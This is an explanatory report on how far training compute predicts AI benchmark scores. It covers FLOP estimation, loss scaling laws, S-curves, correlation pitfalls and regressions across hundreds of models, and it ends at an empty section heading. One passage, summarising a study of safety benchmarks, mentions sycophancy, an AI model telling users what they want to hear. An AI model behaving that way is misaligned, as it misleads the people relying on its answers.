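# Does training compute predict AI benchmark performance, and does the relationship hold across architectures?

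## What are training compute and benchmark scores, and what would it mean for one to predict the other?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which in practice is an addition or a multiplication. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns in two stages. During pretraining, which is long, it processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict the next token better. Post-training is all later training, such as practice on instructions or reinforcement learning. Training compute figures usually cover only pretraining.

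A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is normally the percentage it gets right. Models with more training compute tend to score higher. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that training compute has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, and attributes much of the investment in AI to faith in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or compute. Whether compute predicts a score is a narrower question, and the answer depends on what one already knows about the model.

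### Counting the operations

Anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training text can estimate its compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the derivation for the dense transformer, the standard language-model architecture, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Call the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. When the model processes one token (the forward pass), each parameter enters one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, because each layer now needs two matrix products instead of one. That adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over the whole run:

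C ≈ 6ND

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, applies this formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. D counts tokens processed, so text that the model goes through twice counts twice. The version of the formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* has a separate factor for repeated passes.

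For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation counts only the active parameters, meaning the ones that process a given token. Databricks' DBRX has 36 billion active parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so Epoch estimates its training compute at 6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but activates only 21 billion per token, so using the total would overstate its compute elevenfold.

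The formula also omits the operations transformers use to compare each token with earlier ones in the context, which involve no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that the ratio of omitted operations to counted ones is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it). Their own runs had contexts of 1,024 tokens, so for a width of 1,600 the omission is about 5%. For a width of 8,000 and a context of 96,000 tokens, it would be 100%. Most pretraining uses far shorter contexts, for which the approximation works well. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports full operation counts for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the totals are between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Estimates from hardware time can differ from the formula by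 more. For Llama 3-70B, Epoch gets 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the formula and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from the hours the training chips ran.

### What compute buys first: lower loss

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its loss, not to raise its benchmark scores. The loss is the average error of the model's next-token predictions. On a test text, it equals the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) was e⁻², or about 14%.

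Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second and third terms are the penalties for having a finite number of parameters and a finite amount of training. They shrink slowly as N and D grow. The constants that DeepMind's team published were slightly off, because their fitting program stopped too early and the paper rounded the results. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 usable data points from a figure in DeepMind's paper and refitted the curve, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

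Compute enters only through the product of N and D, while the loss depends on each of them separately. So a developer can spend one budget in many ways, with different results. Here are three ways to spend 4.32 × 10²³ FLOP, with the losses that the refitted formula gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 billion | 300 billion | 1.25 | 2.002 |
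| 60 billion | 1.2 trillion | 20 | 1.983 |
| 9 billion | 8 trillion | 889 | 2.023 |

The gaps look tiny, but a little loss is worth a lot of compute. By the same formula, a model with 32.5 billion parameters and 650 billion tokens would also reach 2.023, for less than a third of the budget. (All three rows lie outside the range of DeepMind's runs, which stopped a little above 16 billion parameters and at 500 billion tokens, so they illustrate the trade-off and are not measurements.)

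The last row uses the size and token count of a real model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, as listed in Epoch's database. A smaller model costs less to run, so a developer who expects many users may accept a higher loss for the same training compute. The middle row follows Hoffmann and colleagues' well-known advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why one ratio can work for compute budgets of all sizes. The best ratio is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is close to zero because α and β are nearly equal.

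Before 2022, developers mostly followed Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. DeepMind's Gopher fit this pattern, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. To test their own formula, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. The two runs also differed in optimiser and a few other details, so not quite all of that gap comes from how compute was divided between model size and training data.

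### What a score measures

Depending on the benchmark, a model must choose among options, give an exact answer, or write a program that passes tests. The score is always an estimate with some noise. Epoch, for example, lists a standard deviation of 3 points for Llama 3.1 405B's 51% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Other errors do not average out over repeated runs, and Kearns lists several, including wrong answer keys and contamination, which means that the test questions were in the training data.

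Multiple choice brings a further complication, since a model can be right by luck. Suppose it can really answer a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance Q_random of guessing right. Its score is then Q = k + (1 − k) × Q_random, and solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

With four options, Q_random is 25%, so a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. The assumption of blind guessing is crude, because a model that can rule out two options will guess better than that. Models also don't reliably start at the chance level. In Epoch's data, Mistral 7B scored 14% on GPQA Diamond, which becomes −15% after the correction. Epoch attributes such results to trouble with the question format. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues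 (2025) took the safer approach of measuring Q_random, by training ten tiny models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and averaging their scores.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, while scores typically stay near the floor, then climb, then level off below 100%. This is partly because a percentage has a floor and a ceiling, but a derivation by Fogelson, Brown and colleagues in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains more of the shape. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If L is the model's avoidable loss per token on this task, the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L), and the chance of getting all T right is e^(−LT), provided the tokens are independent. Since L falls as a power of compute, C, accuracy is e^(−A·T/C^α), where A and α are constants of the task, and this gives an S-curve when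 plotted against the logarithm of C.

For an answer of 20 tokens, successive halvings of the loss give:

| Avoidable loss per token | Accuracy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | −4.0 |
| 0.1 | 14% | −1.9 |
| 0.05 | 37% | −0.5 |
| 0.025 | 61% | 0.4 |
| 0.0125 | 78% | 1.3 |
| 0.00625 | 88% | 2.0 |

Each step down the table multiplies compute by the same factor, but the score rises by 12, 23, 24, 17 and then 10 points. A rule like "ten times the compute adds a certain number of points" can therefore hold for only part of the curve.

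The derivation predicts the shape of the curve better than how quickly scores rise with compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate, using DeepMind's constants, that halving the loss takes roughly 90 times the compute; with the refitted constants, it would take about 49 times. Even at 49 times, raising a score from 14% to 78% would take more than 100,000 times the compute. Researchers therefore fit the steepness to each benchmark instead of deriving it from the general loss.

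The last column of the table gives the log-odds, the usual tool for that fitting. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above, with no floor or ceiling. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a score from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. If scores follow a logistic curve, the most common S-curve in statistics, plotting their log-odds against the logarithm of compute gives a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) write the relationship in this form in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, but use the error rate where others use the score. Epoch AI also fits logistic curves, between its index of general capability and the score on each benchmark. It cautions that near 0% and 100% a wide range of capability corresponds to almost the same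 score, so two models at 97% and 98% may differ greatly in capability.

The logistic curve is only a convenient approximation. The log-odds in the table rise by 2.1, 1.3, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, which is closer to a straight line than the accuracies but still curved. Krajewski and colleagues instead fit −ln Q = A/C^α, which is the derived curve with constants specific to each benchmark. The choice of S-curve makes little difference in the middle of the range, but the curves diverge towards the ends, where forecasts tend to be made.

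### A good fit is not yet a prediction

R² and mean absolute error measure how well a curve fits a set of scores. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared distances of the scores from their average. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that fits no better than a flat line at the average score. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the curve and the observed scores, in percentage points.

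R² is the more popular of the two measures and the easier to misread, because it depends on which models a study includes. If a curve typically misses by 6 points and the models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, R² is 0.91. If the standard deviation is 10, the same misses give an R² of 0.64. A study that includes very small models will therefore report a higher R² than one limited to leading systems, even if its curve is no more accurate. Small samples can also inflate R². Ruan and colleagues point out that scaling fits often rest on three to five models of one family (models of different sizes from one developer, trained in nearly the same way). A straight line fitted to three points with no underlying relationship will have an R² above 0.9 about one time in five.

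A held-out test addresses this problem by fitting the curve on some models and checking it on others. Krajewski and colleagues held out their runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and those with the most tokens per parameter. The mean absolute error was 0.87 points on the runs used for fitting and 1.82 points on the held-out runs. Both errors are small, but only the second, which is about twice the first, measures how well the curve predicts.

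Accuracy also depends on how far the held-out models are from the fitted ones in compute. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the DeepMind loss formula, fitted on smaller runs, did worse on larger ones as the gap in compute widened. Even small errors in the constants can distort predictions for much larger runs. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The unrounded constants from DeepMind's fit implied that the best use of compute was about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the team's other two methods gave 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The corrected fit is still compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

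### Three questions in one

"Does compute predict scores?" can mean at least three things, and a yes to one of them is weak evidence for the others.

If compute predicts scores within a fixed training recipe, scores should rise along a regular curve as compute grows. The recipe is everything about training except the amount of compute, including architecture, data, optimiser and post-training. The proper test is to fit a curve to the smaller models and check how well it predicts the scores of the largest ones. A developer who has trained a series of small models faces the same problem when estimating how a large one will score.

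Comparing models by different developers is harder. Ruan and colleagues give each model family its own slope and starting level, so two families can each follow a perfect line and still score differently at every compute budget. In Epoch's data, Llama 3-70B, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B all have training compute estimates of 7.8 or 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but they scored 22%, 39% and 58% on MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems. Researchers often express such differences as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute one training recipe needs than another to reach the same score. A fair test of prediction across developers fits the relationship on some families and checks it on others.

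Forecasting future models from past ones is harder because newer leading models have had both more compute and better methods, and a curve fitted to compute alone can't separate the two, however carefully it is fitted. Suppose log-odds rise by b for each tenfold increase in compute and by g for each year of better methods. If compute at the frontier grows tenfold every 1.2 years, a curve fitted to leading models by compute alone will have a slope of b + 1.2g, which includes the gains from better methods. Its forecasts can still be right as long as developers keep up that pace. If they slowed to tenfold every 2.4 years, log-odds would rise by b + 2.4g per tenfold increase, and the curve's predictions would be too low. They would also be too low for any new model trained with modest compute, and Epoch finds that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outscore older ones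 with the same compute.

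## How closely do scores follow compute across many published models?

Researchers who can't train dozens of models can collect the published scores of existing ones, estimate each model's training compute and compare the two. This costs little and covers models from many developers. But the models also differ in age, data, architecture and post-training, and companies keep the details of many of the strongest ones secret.

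### Two benchmarks in Epoch's data

Epoch AI compared estimated training compute with accuracy on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 for models released up to early 2025. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored barely above chance. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, it rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but Epoch describes this trend as much noisier.

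Epoch's list of individual scores, which runs to October 2024, allows a rough check on the noise. Twenty of the models tested on GPQA Diamond have compute estimates, and a straight line through them rises by 11 points per tenfold with an R² of about 0.39. On MATH Level 5 only 12 models have estimates. The slope there is also about 11 points, and R² is just 0.17. (Epoch's own slopes include newer models, which may be why they are steeper.)

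Models trained with nearly equal compute can get very different scores. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% on GPQA Diamond with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Qwen1.5 72B scored 29% with 1.3 × 10²⁴. That 13-point gap is slightly larger than the average gain Epoch found from ten times the compute. Llama 3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B used practically the same compute, but their MATH Level 5 scores differ by 36 points, which equals the average gain from about 130 times the compute.

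Some of the scatter comes from errors in the compute estimates. Epoch puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% range from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. It estimated Mistral Large's compute from a press report that training cost less than 20 million euros. For Zhipu AI's GLM-4, it started from a speculative figure of 200 billion parameters and allowed for a tenfold error in either direction. Random errors like these make a fitted line flatter than the true relationship, because they move models along the compute axis without changing their scores.

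The sample is also selective. Of the 20 models with compute estimates on GPQA Diamond, 17 have openly available weights. The top scorer overall, OpenAI's o1-preview at 70%, has no compute estimate, so the trend excludes it.

### Straight lines within families

If developers differ this much, scores should follow compute more closely within one model family. Ruan and colleagues collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, the first component, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation across the eight benchmarks. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, has the largest weight at 0.55, followed by MMLU at 0.45. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, has a weight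 of only 0.08.

The 80% is a statement about how benchmarks relate to one another. It doesn't involve compute at all. Compute enters in the next step, where Ruan and colleagues plot the component against the logarithm of training compute for 12 of the families. In every one the points lie close to a straight line, with R² between 0.94 and 1.00, but the slopes differ more than fourfold. Since the eight weights add up to 2.6, dividing a slope by 2.6 gives the equivalent gain if all eight scores rose equally:

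| Family | Models | R² | Slope per tenfold compute | Equivalent gain on every benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 4 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 22 points |
| Llama-2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 20 points |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 17 points |
| Qwen | 3 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 12 points |
| Falcon | 4 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 11 points |
| Pythia | 8 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 7 points |
| OPT | 8 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 5 points |

An R² above 0.9 is stronger evidence when the family has more models (second column). If compute and score were unrelated, three models would produce an R² that high about one time in five, four models one time in 20, and eight models about one time in 3,000. These odds understate the problem for the smallest families, because a developer's bigger models usually score higher whether or not the relationship is a straight line. If three models are evenly spaced in log compute and their scores rise with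 size in any pattern, R² is at least 0.75. The perfect fit for Llama-2 is therefore weak evidence for a straight line, while the fits for Pythia, OPT and Qwen1.5 are strong evidence. None of these fits is a held-out test, and models in one family can still differ in more than compute, so the next section looks at controlled training runs.

The differences in slope are partly an effect of the S-curve. On MMLU, a four-option test where guessing scores about 25%, the smallest OPT model scored 26% and the largest, with about 500 times the compute, scored 27%. Because MMLU is heavily weighted and the whole OPT family scored near chance on it, the family's slope was bound to be shallow. Llama-2's three models were on the steep part of the same curve, and their scores rose from 44% to 70%. A shallow slope therefore doesn't prove that a recipe makes poor use of extra compute.

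Families also differ in their first component at the same compute. On the fitted lines, a Qwen model with 10²³ FLOP has the same first component as a Llama-2 model with about 3.5 times as much compute. Such ratios change with compute because the lines have different slopes. For example, CodeLlama's line is well below Falcon's at 10²³ FLOP but crosses it just before 10²⁴.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the order of two models. Pythia-12B and Microsoft's phi-2 were each trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. Phi-2 scored 58% on MMLU and 49% on HumanEval, a programming test, while Pythia scored 26% and 12%. But on XWinograd, which tests whether models can interpret ambiguous sentences in several languages, Pythia scored 68% and phi-2 53%. Phi models were trained largely on synthetic text, so much of the difference is probably due to training data, which a later section covers.

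### Compute as a predictor of unseen models

Ruan and colleagues also ran a held-out test across families. In the standard version, they fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the 30 models above that cutoff. For arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff by three quarters because too many of the smaller models already had near-perfect scores.

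They made each prediction in two ways. One curve used only training compute. The other used the first three components of the model's scores on standard benchmarks, leaving out GSM8K when the task was arithmetic. The results below are root-mean-square errors, a measure similar to mean absolute error that gives more weight to large misses:

| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from other scores |
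|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

All four tasks are hard to predict by any method, since earlier work had called them "emergent", meaning that scores stay near the floor and then rise sharply. Still, a prediction that is off by 25 or 35 points is hardly useful, and on every task the other scores predicted performance better than compute did. Ruan and colleagues think compute probably did worse because model families differ in how much performance they get from each FLOP.

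This comparison slightly understates how useful compute is as a predictor, because a developer knows it before training starts but can't know the model's other benchmark scores until the model exists. Compute can be the less accurate predictor and still be the only one available when a company decides whether to pay for a training run.

### Splitting the variation among 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the largest attempt to measure how much compute, developers and other factors each contribute to scores. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and corrected them for guessing. Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. The analysis excludes reasoning models,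 such as OpenAI's o1, which use additional compute while answering.

The regression equation is:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. It has one value for each of three periods, the first lasting twelve months and the other two nine. The developer effect, which the paper calls "secret sauce", is whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others from the same period with the same compute. Ten major developers have their own values, and the rest fall into three groups by the average compute of their models. The model effect is what the other terms leave unexplained.

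To divide the variation among these terms, Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition. When predictors overlap, as compute and developer do, the amount that each one adds to R² depends on which entered the regression first. A Shapley decomposition tries every order and takes the average. The results were:

| Source of variation | All 809 models | 122 models by major developers |
|---|---|---|
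| Training compute | 32% | 45% |
| Developer and period together | 21% | 19% |
| Individual model | 47% | 36% |

Differences between developers account for 14–18% of the variation and make up most of the middle row. In the full sample, the largest share is not explained by compute, developer or period. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of this unexplained variation performs as well as a model at the 10th percentile trained with 41 times as much compute. The gap is about 1.3 in log-odds, enough to separate a score of 35% from one of 65% for models from the same company and period with the same compute.

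Part of the unexplained variation comes from how the dataset counts compute. Of the 809 models, 770 trace back to 211 base models, and many are versions that other people trained further. Mertens and colleagues generally give such a version the token count of its base model. If ten groups fine-tune the same base model and get different scores, compute can't explain the differences. The 32% is therefore a fair estimate for someone choosing among the models on a public leaderboard, but it understates how closely base models' scores follow compute.

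When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis for 785 models on MATH Level 5, the gap between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Epoch's data also showed more scatter in mathematics than on a test of knowledge. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

### From coefficients to points and multipliers

The slope of 0.79 means that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That raises a score from 10% to 20% or from 50% to 69%, but only from 90% to 95%. The slope's standard error is 0.19, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.17. Over that range, a score of 50% would rise to between 60% and 76%.

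Developer effects convert into compute multipliers. Take a company with developer effect ν and a small developer, whose effect is zero by definition. If they release models in the same period, their predicted scores are equal when

0.79 × log₁₀(small developer's compute) = 0.79 × log₁₀(company's compute) + ν

Solving for the ratio of the two budgets gives the multiplier:

M = 10^(ν/0.79)

DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 gives a compute multiplier of 2.3, and Microsoft's effect of 1.41 gives about 60. According to the regression, a small developer would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to match its score.

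Because the slope is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the multiplier a lot. If the slope were one standard error steeper and Microsoft's effect stayed the same, Microsoft's multiplier would fall to 27. If the slope were one standard error shallower, the multiplier would rise to about 230. OpenAI's effect is 0.81, with a standard error of 0.69. This gives a multiplier of 10, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.2 to about 550, even taking the slope as exact. The large public estimates of "secret sauce" are much more reliable for companies with many open models than for the companies most readers want to know about.

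Some multipliers also depend on what the compute figures leave out. Nvidia has the highest multiplier, at about 61. One of its models in the dataset is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what remained on 94 billion tokens. The paper's compute value for Minitron 4B, 10^21.4 FLOP, matches the retraining alone. That value excludes the original training of the larger model, which accounts for most of the compute behind Minitron 4B's abilities.

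Mertens and colleagues compare Minitron 4B, the smallest model by a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, with Google's Flan-UL2, an early model that passed the same mark with 50 times the compute. They attribute the difference about equally to shared progress and to developers' own methods. But some of it arises because Minitron's figure leaves out compute that Nvidia had used earlier.

A single slope also doesn't fit the whole range of compute. When Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models by major developers at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller models and 0.47 for the larger ones. Ten times the compute would lift a small model from 50% to 75% and a large one from 50% to 61%. The gap between the slopes is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

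There are at least two plausible reasons for this. The log-odds on a real benchmark may rise more slowly at high compute, as they do on the curve derived from loss in the first section. Or the compute figures may be less accurate for the largest models, many of them proprietary, which would flatten the line as Epoch's rough estimates do. The paper's regressions can't separate the two effects.

Developer multipliers also change with model size. In the full sample, the coefficients imply that Microsoft uses compute 27 times as efficiently as DeepSeek. The ratio is 20 among smaller models by major developers and only 1.3 among larger ones. Microsoft's advantage seems to lie in making small models, which fits the paper's wider argument that company know-how matters most below the frontier.

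### Why compute can explain a third of the variation and most of the frontier

Compute explains 32% of the variation in this dataset. Using the same data, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but that percentage measures something different.

The 32% describes differences among all 809 models. The middle 90% of them span a 1,300-fold range of compute, so if the logarithms are roughly normally distributed, two models picked at random typically differ in compute by a factor of about eight. With a slope of 0.79, that corresponds to a difference of 0.7 in log-odds. Differences between developers and individual models are often as large, so compute frequently does not predict which of the two models will score higher.

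The frontier comparison involves only two models. Llama 2 70B was the best in the first period, with a score of 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best in the last, with 84.6%. The paper puts their compute at 10^23.9 and 10^27.6 FLOP, a 5,000-fold increase. In the regression, that increase adds 2.9 to the log-odds of the score, more than the actual improvement of 2.5. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the change of developer adds 0.3. The model effect subtracts 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

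The "80–90%" figure rounds the results of a different calculation, which divides each model's score into parts instead of dividing the improvement. Compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the starting point from which compute is counted, which the paper doesn't state. Counting from about 10¹⁸ FLOP reproduces the published percentages. Counting from 10²¹ would give 62% and 84%, and counting from 10²³ would give 34% and 78%. Since no starting point is natural, the breakdown of the improvement is easier to interpret.

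That breakdown rests on GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not published. The figure comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size of proprietary models, and Mertens and colleagues warn that such estimates are very uncertain. It is about 190 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which came out two years earlier. To test how much depends on this one figure, the following table keeps the regression's coefficients and reduces GPT-4.5's compute to a tenth of the published value:

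| Contribution to the gain in log-odds | GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP (published) | GPT-4.5 at 10^26.6 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute still accounts for 84% of the gain, and would account for all of it only if GPT-4.5 used more than about 10^27.1 FLOP. The choice of slope matters more. If the slope for larger models, 0.47, applies to this comparison, compute contributes 1.3 in log-odds under the lower estimate, or about half of the gain.

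Mertens and colleagues checked their result by removing every model whose compute figure came from LifeArchitect.ai. Of the 793 models left, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest in the last period, at 73.2%. They conclude that compute remains the main source of progress, with a contribution of 1.5. The printed breakdown contains an error, because its parts add up to 1.2, its stated total is 2.5, and the gain calculated from the two scores is 1.8. If 1.8 is correct, compute would account for about four fifths of the gain.

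A more serious weakness of the check is that it seems to overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The paper's value of 10^25.8 FLOP matches 6ND with all 671 billion parameters. The usual convention is to count only the active parameters, which gives 10^24.5 FLOP. That is only about four times Llama 2 70B's compute and would account for about 0.5 of the 1.8. Better methods would then explain most of the progress from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3.

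Compute's share of frontier progress could be from about a quarter to all of it, depending on which model represents the frontier, how one counts its operations and which slope applies. Compute was plausibly the largest single factor in getting from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, but 80–90% is more precise than the data allow. Mertens and colleagues also found that frontier progress appears to depend less on compute when they include the ten reasoning models they had left out, and reasoning has become far more important since their data end.

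### How the choice of models changes a correlation

As the first section explained, a wider range of models raises R² even if the predictions get no better. The effect can be large. Suppose that log-odds rise by 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute and that individual models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly the spread of the model effects among major developers. If the models are evenly spread over a range of log compute, these are the values to expect:

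| Largest compute divided by smallest | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The typical prediction error is the same in every row. Epoch's GPQA Diamond scores show how the range of compute affects R² among real models. Across the 20 models with compute estimates, R² was 0.39 and the slope was 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. Without the six models below 10²⁴ FLOP, R² falls to 0.10 and the slope to 4 points. Most of the pattern in the 20 scores comes from the gap between small models scoring near or below chance and the rest. The new slope is very imprecise because only 14 models remain, but it is a reason not to rely on the 12-point rule when comparing two large models from that period.

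Release date also distorts correlations. Among leading models, it makes the effect of compute look larger than it is, because some of the gains came from better methods, as described in the first section. In a mixed sample, it can make the effect look smaller, because many recent models are small and efficient. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-V2 came out 11 months later and scored 42% with about a twentieth of the estimated compute. Pairs like this lower the fitted slope, but they don't show that extra compute is useless for models of the same age.

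Mertens and colleagues include the date in their regression, which is the standard remedy. Their slope for compute didn't change significantly from one period to the next, and using quarterly periods or a smooth time trend made little difference to the shares of variation. But three broad periods don't fully correct for release date, so a company that released most of its models late in the sample can still look efficient partly because of when it released them. The developer and model effects also probably absorbed the later progress in shared methods. The period effects are 0.70 for the second period and 0.69 for the third, which, taken literally, would mean that shared methods improved a great deal between the first period and the second and then stopped improving.

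The same two problems affect correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, for every pair in a set of at least 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This supports the idea of a general capability behind many scores, as in Ruan and colleagues' first component.

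But Epoch warns that the values depend on which models took each test. The results for METR Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and some of those may well rank in a different order on other benchmarks.

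*Safetywashing* (2024) examined benchmarks meant to measure AI safety and found that about half of them closely track general capabilities and training compute. Tests of truthfulness and alignment were among those highly correlated with capabilities, while tests of bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had relatively low correlations. The correlation was negative for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

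The paper argues that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Release date again makes it harder to isolate the effect of compute. If companies put more effort into safety training as their models grew, compute and safety scores would rise together even if compute contributed nothing to safety.

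## How predictable are scores when only the amount of compute changes?

Published models differ in more than compute, which makes their scores hard to compare. A developer can avoid this by training a series of models with the same recipe, each with more compute than the last. The developer can then test whether the smaller models' scores predict the score of a model trained with a hundred or a thousand times as much compute.

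A developer who uses more training compute must add parameters, tokens or both, so compute never changes alone. The simplest tests fix the ratio of tokens to parameters, usually near the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and treat compute as a single variable. Others treat parameters and tokens as separate variables.

### Two ways to forecast a score

The two-stage method forecasts the loss and then converts it into a score:

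1. Train a series of small models and measure each one's loss. Many researchers measure it only on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, which gives a "task loss".
2. Fit a power law that relates loss to compute (the loss curve) and read off the loss to expect from the large model.
3. Fit an S-curve that relates score to loss (the score curve).
4. Enter the predicted loss into the score curve.

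Loss is a useful intermediate step between compute and score because it falls smoothly even while scores are still near chance. The curve relating loss to score can also be fitted with extra data, such as snapshots saved during training or results from older models. But any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score, and where the curve is steep, a small error in loss can shift the predicted score by many points.

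The direct method skips the loss and fits the score to compute. Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, use the law from the first section, −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is the score after correction for guessing and A and α are constants of the benchmark. Suppose a small model scores 50% with 10²¹ FLOP and a larger one 60% with 10²² FLOP, both after the correction:

- −ln 0.50 is 0.693, and −ln 0.60 is 0.511.
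- Ten times the compute has therefore multiplied −ln Q by 0.511/0.693, or 0.737. This factor equals 10^(−α), so α ≈ 0.13.
- At 10²³ FLOP, −ln Q should be 0.511 × 0.737 = 0.376. That makes Q equal to e^(−0.376), or about 69%.

On a test with four options per question, this corresponds to a raw score of about 76% before correcting for guessing. A curve like this always fits two points perfectly, so in practice researchers use many more. If noise had raised or lowered the 60% by one point, the corrected forecast would have been 70% or 67%.

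### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

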